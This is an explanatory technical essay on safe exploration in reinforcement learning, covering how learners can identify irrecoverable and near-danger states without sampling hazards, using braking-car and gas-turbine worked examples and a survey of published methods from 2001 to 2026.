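# Learning safety boundaries when hazardous states cannot be sampled

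## Why the dangerous examples are missing and what has to be learned

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the program observes a *state*, a description of its situation such as a car's speed and distance to an obstacle, and picks an *action*, such as braking. The surroundings then move to a new state and return a *reward*, a number that rates the step. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action, and the program learns by changing its policy to accumulate more reward over time. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard formal version, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action,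 a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Safe exploration is the problem of learning this way when some states are harmful. The most common formulation adds a cost signal alongside the reward and caps the expected total cost. Because the cap applies to an expectation, it still permits some collisions. A stricter formulation allows no collisions at any step, including during training. Kushwaha and colleagues describe such hard constraints as challenging for learning.

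The difficulty is that the learner gets its labels from the states it visits. Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps an estimate of the discounted reward that follows each action in each state. After every step, it adjusts the estimate for the state and action it just tried, using the reward received and the estimates at the next state. In the simplest version, which stores the estimates in a table, all other entries stay the same. A penalty for collisions therefore enters the table only after a collision, and it affects the estimates for earlier states only as the learner passes through them again. A neural network used in place of the table does change its estimates at unvisited states, but only by extrapolating from visited ones.

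García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that without prior knowledge, random exploration has to visit an undesirable state before it can label it as undesirable. Their example is a hovering helicopter, which may crash constantly if the learner tries random actions often enough. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, make the same point about algorithms that do not predict the next state. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, observe that most safe reinforcement learning methods still visit unsafe states during training, and that even safety critics (learned functions that estimate how risky an action is) need exposure to unsafe transitions.

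Avoiding danger during training can leave an agent unsafe after deployment. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) reports a two-dimensional navigation task with a trap region, in which agents trained with the comparison methods had to enter unsafe states before a user could label those states. They rarely did so during training, so they learned little about the trap and often got caught in it once deployed.

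### Three regions around a braking car

Danger usually begins before any harm occurs. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a car travelling at 80 km/h. No amount of braking can prevent a collision when the car is one metre from the curb, but many actions remain open when it is a kilometre away.

To put figures on the states in between, suppose that the car brakes at 8 m/s² and that a fixed obstacle stands straight ahead. The stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, that comes to 30.9 m. Suppose also that the car can only brake or hold its speed, and that its controller chooses between the two every half second. Holding speed for one interval uses up 11.1 m. The states at 80 km/h then fall into these classes:

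- The *hazardous* state is contact with the obstacle, where the harm itself occurs.
- States closer than 30.9 m are *irrecoverable*. At 20 m, full braking still ends in a collision after 1.1 seconds, at about 47 km/h.
- States from 30.9 to 42.0 m are *near-danger*. At 35 m the car can still stop, but if it holds its speed for half a second it will be at 23.9 m, where it no longer can.
- States beyond 42.0 m are *desired*. Either action is acceptable, because braking will still work at the next decision.

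The irrecoverable and near-danger states together make up the *undesired* region. At 40 km/h, the irrecoverable states extend to 7.7 m and the near-danger states to 13.3 m; at 120 km/h, these limits are 69.4 m and 86.1 m. The regions are therefore areas in a plane of distance and speed, and a given spot on the road can belong to any of them, depending on the car's speed. The limits also change with road conditions. On a wet road that halves the braking, the stopping distance at 80 km/h doubles to 61.7 m. A controller that chose an action every tenth of a second would shrink the near-danger band from 11.1 m to 2.2 m.

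A designer can usually name the hazardous states, such as a crash, a fall, or a spike in a patient's blood glucose, but the irrecoverable states are harder to identify. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that once the practitioner has specified the unsafe states, the dynamics (the rule that gives the next state) uniquely determine which other states are irrecoverable and which are safe. Thomas and colleagues let the engineer specify the violations but not the irrecoverable states, since that would require knowing the dynamics. The arithmetic above was easy because the braking formula was available. A learner that knows the obstacle is dangerous but doesn't know the formula still has to find the lines at 30.9 and 42.0 m.

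### What different authors call these regions

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* that researchers use the word "safe" inconsistently. They call a state safe if it is not yet a failure, and *viable* if some policy can avoid failure from it. For example, a car on a slope with an engine too weak to climb back up is safe because it has not crashed, but unviable because no policy can prevent a crash.

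Five other works each use different terms. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues drew the distinctions for gas turbine control in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008). García and Fernández sort states by their distance from stored experience. Yang, Chen and Gombolay's method, CBFIRL, places a forbidden set in front of the danger (*Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, 2022). Sue and colleagues learn a filter that replaces risky actions. Doan, Le and Ta train a network to place safe and unsafe observations far apart in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025).

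| Work | Hazardous | Irrecoverable | Near-danger | Desired | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans and colleagues | fatal | supercritical | critical | safe | "Fatal" describes transitions and actions, not states |
| García and Fernández | error state | no separate name | no separate name | known state (nearest match) | "Unknown" covers error states and harmless unvisited ones |
| Yang and colleagues | dangerous | no separate name | potentially dangerous (nearest match) | safe | One forbidden set, with no test of whether escape is possible |
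| Sue and colleagues | unsafe | irrecoverable | safe | safe | No separate class for near-danger states |
| Doan and colleagues | safety violation | undesirable or safe | undesirable or safe | safe | "Undesirable" looks only one step ahead |

The largest disagreement is in the last row, where it is easy to miss. Doan and colleagues call a state undesirable if some action may lead to a violation in the very next step. By that definition the car at 20 m is in a safe state, because neither braking nor holding speed produces a collision within half a second, even though the crash is already certain. This is harmless in the grid worlds where Doan and colleagues ran their tests, because the agent moves one cell at a time and can always turn away from the lava, but it would matter a great deal if the agent had momentum.

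The scheme of García and Fernández measures how familiar a state is, not how dangerous it is. A state is known if it lies within a set distance of a stored case, so a car half a kilometre from any obstacle is in an unknown state if no similar case is stored. Definitions also differ in how they treat chance. Hans and colleagues call a state supercritical if no policy can *guarantee* that harm never follows, so even a tiny unavoidable risk makes a state supercritical. Eisele and colleagues require only that some policy avoid failure with high probability over a finite horizon, and the same state could meet that requirement.

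### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Two worlds can have the same dynamics and rewards at every state the learner has visited but differ at one unvisited state, which is harmless in the first world and hazardous in the second. The learner's data are identical in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Entering the state causes harm in the second world, while staying out gives up any benefit the state offers in the first. Randomising does not solve the problem, because a learner that enters with probability p makes the wrong choice with probability p in the second world and 1 − p in the first, and the larger of these is at least one half. More data from the visited states would not help either, because the worlds are identical there.

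*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which.

Liaw and Plaut (2025) prove a quantitative version in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input and either abstains, which earns nothing and reveals nothing, or commits to a fixed policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and it changes between two inputs by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the good world, committing always earns 1. In the bad world, it earns 1 minus L times the distance from a familiar input, so the two worlds agree exactly at that input. Suppose also that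 every input the learner sees lies at distance T from the familiar one, and that a coin flip determines the world. A learner that ever commits loses LT − 1 in the bad world, an average loss of at least (LT − 1)/2. A learner that never commits misses a gain of 1 in every round in the good world, an average of at least T/2. Either way, the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

This result depends on every input being far from any familiar one. If committing earns 1 at a familiar input, smoothness guarantees that it cannot become harmful within a distance of 1/L, but guarantees nothing farther away. For inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give a cautious algorithm whose average shortfall per round tends to zero, although their bound worsens exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

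In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that explore enough to eventually become optimal in any computable environment. Such an agent must keep trying everything. They prove that, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, every event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach, with probability 1. Since the agent's own destruction is one such event, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. More exploration alone therefore does not solve the problem. The theorem covers a very general setting in the limit of infinite time, so it gives no crash rate for any real robot.

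Plaut and colleagues classify approaches to this problem by what they assume. The most common assumption is that every error is recoverable, because someone resets the learner or because every state can be reached from every other. Cohen and colleagues object that such an environment contains no real danger, so the assumption avoids the problem. Other work assumes that the learner already knows the safety constraint or a policy that satisfies it. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) assumes such a policy, on the grounds that a learner starting with no information cannot ensure zero violations with high probability. The remaining approach relies on a mentor who shows the learner the right action when asked.

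Recent methods still need some safety information in advance. Eisele and colleagues start from a given set of failure states and some initial data from the environment. Lim and colleagues assume a stochastic policy whose trajectories stay inside the safe set, and acknowledge that finding one may be trivial in some environments and hard in others.

### The boundary and its two errors

The learner's output can be a *boundary function* h, which assigns a number to every state. A state is accepted if h is zero or more and rejected otherwise, so the boundary lies where h equals zero. For the car, h can be d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the obstacle. At 80 km/h, this puts the boundary at 30.9 m. Also subtracting the distance the car covers in half a second moves it to 42.0 m.

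While the car brakes, d and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so h stays constant and a car that starts on the accepted side can remain there. A boundary function is a *barrier function* if, from every state on the accepted side, some action keeps the system on that side. The plain distance d is not a barrier function, because it is positive at 20 m even though both actions lead to contact.

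The function h is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples, with a penalty whenever an accepted example gets a negative value or a forbidden example gets a positive one. Without forbidden examples, a function that equals 1 everywhere incurs no penalty, even though it accepts every state, including those inside the obstacle.

A learned boundary can accept a hazardous or irrecoverable state, such as the car at 25 m (a *missed danger*), or reject an acceptable one, such as the car at 200 m (a *needless exclusion*). For the car at 80 km/h, a boundary anywhere between 30.9 and 42.0 m avoids both errors if the controller brakes as soon as the car crosses it. Moving the boundary trades one error against the other. Sue and colleagues, for instance, accept an action when its learned safety value exceeds a threshold. The ideal threshold is zero, but learned values are inaccurate, and raising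 the threshold makes the filter more conservative.

A learner discovers a missed danger when it crashes, but it can wrongly exclude safe states indefinitely because it never visits them to learn that they are safe. Hans and colleagues saw this second error in a turbine simulation, where a poorly learned backup policy (the routine that leads the system back to safety) made actions look unsafe too early and shrank the explored area. Doan and colleagues describe a worse case, in which rewards are rare and an overcautious check can leave the agent stuck in a safe corner, unable to finish its task. Both failures would improve an agent's score if it were based only on the number of violations.

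### Two things called a buffer

A buffer can be a *zone* in the state space, a band of undesired states that every path into danger must cross. Yang and colleagues use this kind. They cannot ask demonstrators to hurt themselves or wreck a robot to supply dangerous examples, so they define potentially dangerous states as a set that the agent must pass through before it reaches danger, and require h to be negative there. An agent that stays out of the zone cannot reach danger, so the training data need no examples of dangerous states.

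In its other sense, a buffer is a store of examples, like the replay buffer in ordinary reinforcement learning. Doan and colleagues keep encoded observations of unsafe states in one and compare each new observation with a sample from it. This doesn't remove the need for dangerous examples, because the buffer fills only as the agent encounters unsafe states. Letting the agent do so is acceptable in a grid world but not on a road.

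The two fit together when the store holds states from the zone. Near-danger states suit this purpose because, by definition, no action leads straight from a desired state to an irrecoverable or hazardous one. Every path from the desired region into danger therefore passes through at least one near-danger state. For the car, the band is 11.1 m wide, which is the distance the car covers between two decisions, and it could jump a narrower one. A learner can also visit these states and come back, if it has a backup policy that brakes in time. The states still need labels. Yang and colleagues generated theirs in code, collecting 1,024 states in which the agent was closer to an obstacle than a chosen threshold, and that threshold is their answer to the two-worlds problem.

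## Estimating danger from recorded failures (from 2001)

One way to identify dangerous states is to let the learner fail, record each failure, and estimate how likely every other state is to lead to failure. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, proposed an algorithm that searches for a rewarding policy whose risk stays below a chosen limit. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, developed the approach and tried it on an industrial control task.

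### Risk as a second return

Geibel and Wysotzki call hazardous states *error states*. They define the *risk* of a state under a policy as the probability that following the policy from that state leads to an error state. To make risk learnable, they write it as a second return, separate from the reward. The learner receives 1 on the step that enters an error state and 0 on every other step. A run ends at its first error state, so the total is 1 or 0, and its average over many runs is the probability of failure.

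The learner can now estimate risk by trial, much as Q-learning estimates reward. Let R(s, a) be the estimated risk of taking action a in state s. After a step to a new state s′, the update is

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + α[c + R(s′, a′) − R(s, a)],

where c is the second signal, a′ is the action the policy prefers in s′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the run has ended, R(s′, a′) counts as zero.

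The braking car shows how slowly these estimates spread through a table. Suppose α is 1, every estimate starts at 0, and the car holds its speed of 80 km/h from 35 m. It passes 23.9, 12.8 and 1.7 m and then hits the obstacle. The crash changes only one entry, the risk of holding speed at 1.7 m. Braking there still has an estimated risk of 0, so a learner that prefers low risk will brake there next time and crash again. The risk estimates at 12.8 m can rise only after both actions have failed at 1.7 m. The learner therefore needs many crashes before it learns that it should brake at 35 m.

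Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm weighs risk against reward by choosing the action with the highest ξQ(s, a) − R(s, a), where Q is the usual reward estimate, R is the estimated risk, and ξ is a weight. It starts at ξ = 0, where only risk affects the choice, and raises ξ until the risk exceeds the user's limit, ω. In a small grid world with ω = 0.13, the final ξ was 0.64.

Geibel and Wysotzki argue that simply giving error states a large negative reward is not enough. An ordinary return combines the probability of failure with its timing and the learner's other rewards. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a penalty that arrives after 50 steps counts for about half a percent of its size. A user who wants to keep the probability of failure below 13 percent therefore can't work out the right penalty from that limit alone.

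The industrial task was to control a feed tank upstream of a distillation column. Inflows to the tank vary at random, and the controller has to keep the outflow near a set rate while keeping the tank within its permitted range. Raising the required probability of staying within the limits from 0.8 to 0.9 increased the squared deviation from the set rate from 0.00758 to 0.02 for the better of two controllers, and from 0.0123 to 0.0484 for the other. On the full version of the problem, the lowest risk of any policy found was 0.062, so none of them could have met a 95 percent reliability requirement. The method also could not guarantee a policy's safety in advance, because the learner discovers the risk only from experience.

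### A separate store for danger

A neural network can forget what it has learned, whereas a table keeps every entry until the learner changes it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate rewards with a neural network, usually trained on a replay buffer of recent experience. As the learner gets better at avoiding catastrophes, old ones drop out of the buffer. The network then trains only on other states, its estimates for the catastrophic ones drift, and the policy eventually returns to them. Keeping all experience doesn't solve the problem, because catastrophes become a vanishing share of the samples.

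Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, gives dangerous states a store of their own. When a catastrophe occurs, the k states that came just before it go into a danger store, and the earlier states of the episode go into a safe store. The number k is the *fear radius*. A classifier F trains on batches drawn half from each store, so danger makes up half of its examples however rare catastrophes become. Its output, a number from 0 to 1, estimates how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within k steps. The Q-network then trains toward

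r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where the maximum is over the next actions and λ, the *fear factor*, sets the size of the penalty. Approaching danger now costs something even when no catastrophe follows.

In the braking car example, no single fear radius works at 40, 80 and 120 km/h. A car that holds 80 km/h makes its last four decisions 44.4, 33.3, 22.2 and 11.1 m before impact. With a radius of 2, the danger store receives only the states at 22.2 and 11.1 m, where a crash is already certain. A radius of 3 adds the near-danger state at 33.3 m, where braking still helps. At 120 km/h, the last four states are all irrecoverable, so the radius has to be 5. At 40 km/h, a radius of 3 already includes a desired state.

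Lipton and colleagues had this problem with Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. With a short radius, some runs lasted millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the classifier signalled danger for exactly the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, which warned the learner earlier. They settled on a radius of 20.

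Lipton and colleagues got their clearest result on Adventure Seeker, a toy problem they designed to provoke forgetting. A player on a hill earns more the higher she stands but dies if she steps off either end. An ordinary DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but then began always walking uphill and over the edge. With intrinsic fear and a radius of 5, every learner stopped dying within 14 runs. Sampling the catastrophic states more often without marking out a danger zone did no better than the ordinary DQN.

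Results on the Atari games were more mixed. Each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the learner with intrinsic fear earned more reward and lost fewer lives than the ordinary DQN. In Seaquest it earned more reward but died about as often, perhaps because it had found a way to trade lives for points. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the learner with intrinsic fear improved rapidly.

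Lipton and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, a policy that is optimal under the penalty loses at most λε in average reward. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so this bound is useful only if ε is well below 1/40. It does not limit the number of catastrophes.

Ten years later, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) still used the two stores in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with one store of safe examples and another that served as a long-term memory of rare falls. They labeled a state unsafe if a fall followed within a horizon of H steps, and gave the example less weight the further off the fall was, because the link between the two was less certain. The resulting safety estimate steered the robot more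 directly than a penalty does, through a filter that changed each action only as much as needed to keep the predicted safety from dropping too far. In tests with stronger pushes and rougher ground than in training, a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. At 50 steps the filter tended to become overcautious, which reduced the robot's reward and sometimes its success rate.

### Why "safe" labels are unreliable

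A recorded failure shows that a state can lead to harm, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the state is safe. Lipton and colleagues define a danger state by the shortest path to a catastrophe, yet they fill the stores according to what happened in each episode. If the car holds 80 km/h until it is 32 m from the obstacle and then brakes fully, it stops about a metre short. The states leading up to this near miss go into the safe store, just as they would after a comfortable drive.

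Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, point out that calling a state-action pair safe means that it *never* leads to an unsafe state, which is hard to judge from experience. They therefore avoid safe labels altogether. Their classifier compares pairs from failures with pairs drawn from all experience, good and bad. If p(x | fail) is how often pair x appears in failing runs, p(fail) is the share of runs that fail, and p(x) is how often x appears overall, the ideal classifier outputs

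F(x) = p(x | fail) p(fail) / [p(x | fail) p(fail) + p(x)].

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of failure given x is F/(1 − F). For instance, if a pair occurs 100 times and 30 of those runs fail, F is 30/130, or about 0.23, and F/(1 − F) gives the 30 percent failure rate. Failures are a subset of all experience, so F can't exceed one half, and Zhang and Guo rescale the network's output to stay within that limit.

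This avoids a false claim about the other 70 runs, but it adds no information about them. A pair that has never been followed by a failure still gets a risk near zero, however close it came to one. Another weakness is that Zhang and Guo's listed algorithm adds only the last pair before a violation to the set of failure examples, so any earlier warning depends on how the network generalises.

Zhang and Guo multiply the predicted risk by a penalty factor and subtract the result from the reward. They also stop a run when the risk exceeds 0.9. To work out how early this happens, they assume that risk rises in a straight line along a failing run. If it starts at zero, a run that would fail after 20 steps stops after 18. Two steps before impact, the car travelling at 80 km/h is 22.2 m away, too close to brake in time. Under the same assumption, for a run that would fail after 100 steps and a discount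 factor of 0.99, the penalty factor has to exceed about 18 times the gap between the largest and smallest reward.

They tested the method on four simulated robots, with three runs each, and counted falls during training. It clearly outperformed two other methods without a dynamics model. Thomas and colleagues' method does learn such a model, which predicts the next state. The new method did slightly worse than theirs on two robots, where it needed more unsafe examples early on, and better on the other two.

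Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, apply the same caution to *skills*, short sequences of actions learned from demonstrations. They label a skill dangerous if a violation follows it and leave all others unlabelled. To train a classifier on this data, they estimate what share of all examples is dangerous. They then compute the classifier's loss as if every unlabelled example were safe, and subtract the hidden dangerous examples' contribution, which they estimate from the known ones. The correction works only if the recorded dangers resemble the unrecorded ones, so the classifier still treats unrecorded kinds of danger as safe.

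### Violation counts from 2025

Penalties for early failures can also teach a learner too much caution. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a grid world where the learner must cross an island without stepping into water. After some early failures, a DQN gave low values to nearly every state and shuffled back and forth near the start. When Mani and colleagues added the distance to the nearest water to the DQN's input, it explored more and learned to reach the goal.

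Real tasks rarely supply such a distance, so Mani and colleagues train a network to predict it. After each episode, they label every state with the number of steps left before an unsafe state. If the episode contained no unsafe state, they give all its states the maximum value, usually 40 steps. The network outputs a probability for each range of distances, and the learner receives these probabilities as part of its observation, with no fixed rule for how to use them.

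Mani and colleagues added this information to four existing safe reinforcement learning algorithms. In one task, a simulated hand turns a pen and fails if it drops the pen. In another, a simulated car drives through traffic, and each collision adds to a total cost. The figures are averages over five runs and cover all of training.

| Algorithm | Pen drops, original | Pen drops, with safety information | Driving cost, original | Driving cost, with safety information |
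|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 | 4,797 | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 | 5,311 | 2,471 | 2,001 |
| SauteRL | 9,100 | 6,316 | 10,170 | 8,682 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 4,626 | 2,966 | 2,889 |

Pen drops fell by 20 to 31 percent, but even the best hand dropped the pen more than 4,600 times. The hand also earned more reward with every algorithm. The driving results were less consistent. CPO's cost fell by about a quarter and its success rate rose from 9 to 47 percent, but the change in CRPO's cost was far smaller than the variation between runs.

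Those counts also depend on a tolerance for failure. Mani and colleagues allowed an average of 0.1 failures per episode in the pen task, because with a limit of zero the learner learned nothing about the task, and with a limit of 0.01 it settled on not moving. The labels can also still miss danger that lies many steps ahead. In Mani and colleagues' example, a long one-way track ends in an unsafe state. Its first stretch counts as low risk because the danger is too many steps away, even though a learner that enters the track can't turn back.

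### How many failures buy certainty

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* that, in some settings, a learner can identify every danger after a finite amount of damage. They define *exposure* as the number of times the learner makes an unsafe choice, whether or not harm follows.

The simplest case is a row of slot machines, some of which can cause damage. The learner keeps trying machines and permanently drops any that does harm. A machine that causes damage with probability μ is tried 1/μ times on average before being dropped, so the expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/μ over the unsafe machines. A machine that does harm once in a hundred tries adds 100 to this sum. The learner never drops a harmless machine, and it eventually suffers damage exactly once from each unsafe one.

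If the user tolerates a small rate of damage, a single accident is no longer enough to rule out a machine, so the learner has to run a statistical test on each one. A looser test catches bad machines sooner, which reduces exposure to damage, but it also excludes more good ones.

With states and actions in place of machines, harm can arrive several steps after the choice that caused it. Castellano and colleagues give each state-action pair a value of 0 until they know it to be unsafe, and −∞ from then on. A pair becomes unsafe if it causes damage directly, or if it leads to a state where every action is unsafe. This last rule is what separates irrecoverable states from merely dangerous ones. The expected exposure is at most

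(L + 1) · |S||A| / ρ · log(|S||A| + 1),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, L is the longest delay before damage can show itself, and ρ is a lower bound on the probability of any transition that can happen at all. Long delays and rare transitions both raise the cost. The formula doesn't depend on how accurately the learner estimates rewards, which is why Castellano and colleagues argue that learning what is safe takes far fewer samples than learning what is best.

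The guarantee assumes that states and actions are finite in number, that every possible transition has probability at least ρ, and that the learner can try any action in any state on request. A simulator can meet the last condition, but a car on a road can't start from an arbitrary speed one metre from a wall. The bound is also loose. Castellano and colleagues tested a simulated robot that steers around an obstacle in a walled square, and divided its states and actions into 28,224 pairs. If every outcome were certain and immediate, trying each pair once would be enough, but the formula would still give about 289,000 unsafe choices.

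In the experiment, the robot spent two million episodes learning which pairs to avoid. Each episode ended when the robot hit something or after 100 steps. A second learner then used this knowledge to reach a goal. It succeeded in all 100 test runs, while ordinary Q-learning succeeded in 49 after 50,000 episodes. This comparison doesn't count the two million earlier episodes.

### Before the first failure

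Recorded failures can show a learner which states lead to harm, and a separate store can keep it from forgetting them, but each of these methods starts with no recorded failures. Lipton and colleagues' danger store is empty until the first catastrophe. Without recorded failures, the failure term in Zhang and Guo's comparison vanishes, and training pushes the predicted risk toward zero everywhere. Zhang and Guo accept that a learner will inevitably meet unsafe states early in an unknown environment, and Castellano and colleagues call unsafe events during training unavoidable.

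Generalisation can reduce the number of later failures. A network trained on close-up observations of one wall may recognise the next, but generalisation helps less when the next danger is of a different kind. Cart-Pole has four ways to fail, since the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either end of the track. Examples of the pole falling are little help in predicting where the track ends.

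Starting with every risk estimate at 1 would prevent the first failure, but the learner would then have no reason to move. The examples of failure could instead come from elsewhere. Zhang and Guo's later method begins with demonstrations that contain a few violations, which a human expert or another trained system has already committed.

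## Separating states from which harm can no longer be avoided (from 2008)

A learner that relies on recorded failures has no protection against the first one. But in some systems trouble builds up gradually, and the learner can measure it well before anything breaks. Hans and colleagues, who worked on controllers for industrial plants, used these early signs to work out which states a learner can still leave without harm.

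### Four classes, with a gas turbine as the example

Hans and colleagues call a transition *fatal* if its reward falls below a safety threshold. Their *supercritical*, *critical* and *safe* states correspond to the irrecoverable, near-danger and desired states of the braking car, with a fatal transition in place of the collision.

A policy counts as safe if it leads from every critical state back to a safe one without a fatal transition, and never moves from a safe state to a critical one. Exploration can be safe only if such a policy exists and the learner starts in a safe state.

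Their test problem, BurnSim, is a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. The state consists of the fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and the humming m. At each step, the controller lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it, or raises it by 0.05. If f′ is the new fuel level, the new humming and the reward are

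m′ = max(2f′m, f′/5),

r = 4f′² − ((m′ − f′/5)/5)²,

and a transition is fatal if r is below −1.

At a fuel level of 0.9, the first term of the reward is 3.24, so a transition is fatal only if the second exceeds 4.24, which takes humming above about 10.5. But humming is multiplied by 2f′ at every step, so it grows as long as the fuel is above 0.5, and the controller needs eight steps to get from 0.9 down to 0.5. Over those steps, humming grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.0, or about 9.8. At a fuel level of 0.5, a transition is fatal if humming is above 7.17. Any start at 0.9 with humming above 7.17/9.8, or about 0.73, therefore ends in a fatal transition even if the controller cuts fuel at every step. No other sequence of actions prevents this, because every route down to 0.5 passes through the same fuel levels, extra steps on the way only add to the humming,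 and staying above 0.5 lets it grow without limit.

The irrecoverable states at this fuel level thus run from 0.73 to 10.5, and the near-danger states from 0.21 to 0.73. Only the states from 0.18 to 0.21 are desired, where 0.18 is the lowest humming possible at this fuel level. The reward provides almost no information about these limits. The last column of the table applies if the controller lowers the fuel to 0.4 and then alternates between 0.4 and 0.45.

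| Humming at fuel 0.9 | Reward for reaching this state | Lowest reward still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.24 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 3.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 3.23 | −0.83 |
| 0.75 | 3.23 | −1.10 |
| 1.00 | 3.21 | −2.77 |

### A safety function and a backup policy

The first of Hans and colleagues' two tools, the *safety function*, estimates that last column. For each action in each state, it predicts the lowest reward the learner would receive if it took the action and then followed a backup policy. The learner records these lowest rewards as it explores and fits a local quadratic function of fuel and humming to them, so that it can also predict the lowest reward for actions it has not yet tried. It rejects an action if the predicted lowest reward is below −1.

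The data need not contain any fatal transitions, because the lowest reward falls steadily closer to the boundary. A learner that has seen lowest rewards of 0.47, 0.06 and −0.83 has good reason to stop. This works only because humming is a harm that comes in degrees. If the reward stayed at 3 until the turbine broke, every recovery would look equally good, and the learner would have no trend to extrapolate.

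The backup policy is the second tool. Many plants already have a cautious controller that can serve, such as the simple rule behind the table. Where none exists, the learner has to derive one from records of the plant in operation. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a poor way to do this because it adds rewards up. From humming of 0.75, the eight rewards on the way down to a fuel level of 0.5 total about 6.7, although the last of them is fatal. Hans and colleagues therefore replace the sum with a minimum:

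Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

The value of an action is the lowest reward that will follow it if each transition leads to the worst possible next state and the best actions are chosen afterwards. Because only the lowest reward counts, high rewards at other steps can't make up for a fatal one. The backup policy picks the action with the highest value, so it maximises the worst reward to come.

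Hans and colleagues ask for a *non-trivial* solution of this equation. If no reward is ever as low as −100, setting Q to −100 everywhere also solves it, because both sides equal −100, but this would classify every state as one from which harm can't be avoided.

### Exploring level by level

The learner uses the safety function and the backup policy to explore outward from its starting state, which has level 0. It first tries every action that the safety function accepts in the level-0 states. Each new state it finds this way gets level 1, while a state discovered during a backup manoeuvre gets the same level as the state before it. Once the learner has tried all the accepted actions at one level, it moves on to the next. If it reaches an unknown state and can't pick a safe action, the backup policy takes over and returns it to a known state.

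To reach a state with untried actions, the learner searches a graph of the transitions it has seen. This works only in small deterministic problems. For larger ones, Hans and colleagues group similar states into clusters and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a way to the target cluster.

One experiment used the hand-written backup rule and graph search, and another used clusters and a backup policy learned from a teacher's run of 324 transitions. Neither produced a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the area that a learner can explore safely. The second covered less because the short teacher run produced a weak backup policy.

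The smaller area did little harm to the final controllers' performance. A neural network method reached the best possible average reward, 1.166, when trained on the data from either experiment. Dynamic programming, which generalised less well to unvisited states, reached 1.164 with the first set of data and 1.132 with the second. These results come from a deterministic simulation with two state variables. Hans and colleagues left open how randomness, many variables, and errors in the safety function would affect the method.

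### The same boundary in control theory

Control engineers compute this kind of boundary with *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis*. The engineer first defines a safety margin g(s), which is negative in hazardous states and zero or more elsewhere, such as the distance to an obstacle. The value V(s) is the lowest margin along a path that starts in s, for the policy that makes this lowest margin as high as possible. As *CrossSafe* (2026) sets out, it satisfies

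V(s) = min[g(s), max over a of V(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows action a. This is Hans and colleagues' equation for a deterministic system, with the margin in place of the reward.

The boundary lies where V is zero. If V(s) is negative, every path from s leads to harm. If V(s) is zero or more, some action leads to a state where V is also zero or more, so the exact V is a barrier function. The exact V also classifies as safe every state from which the system can avoid harm, so it makes neither of the two possible errors of a learned boundary. The standard analysis assumes that outside disturbances, such as wind, always push the system in the worst direction.

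The classical method needs a dynamics model and stores V on a grid. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that engineers have used it in practice on systems with at most six state variables, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a six-variable grid has a trillion entries.

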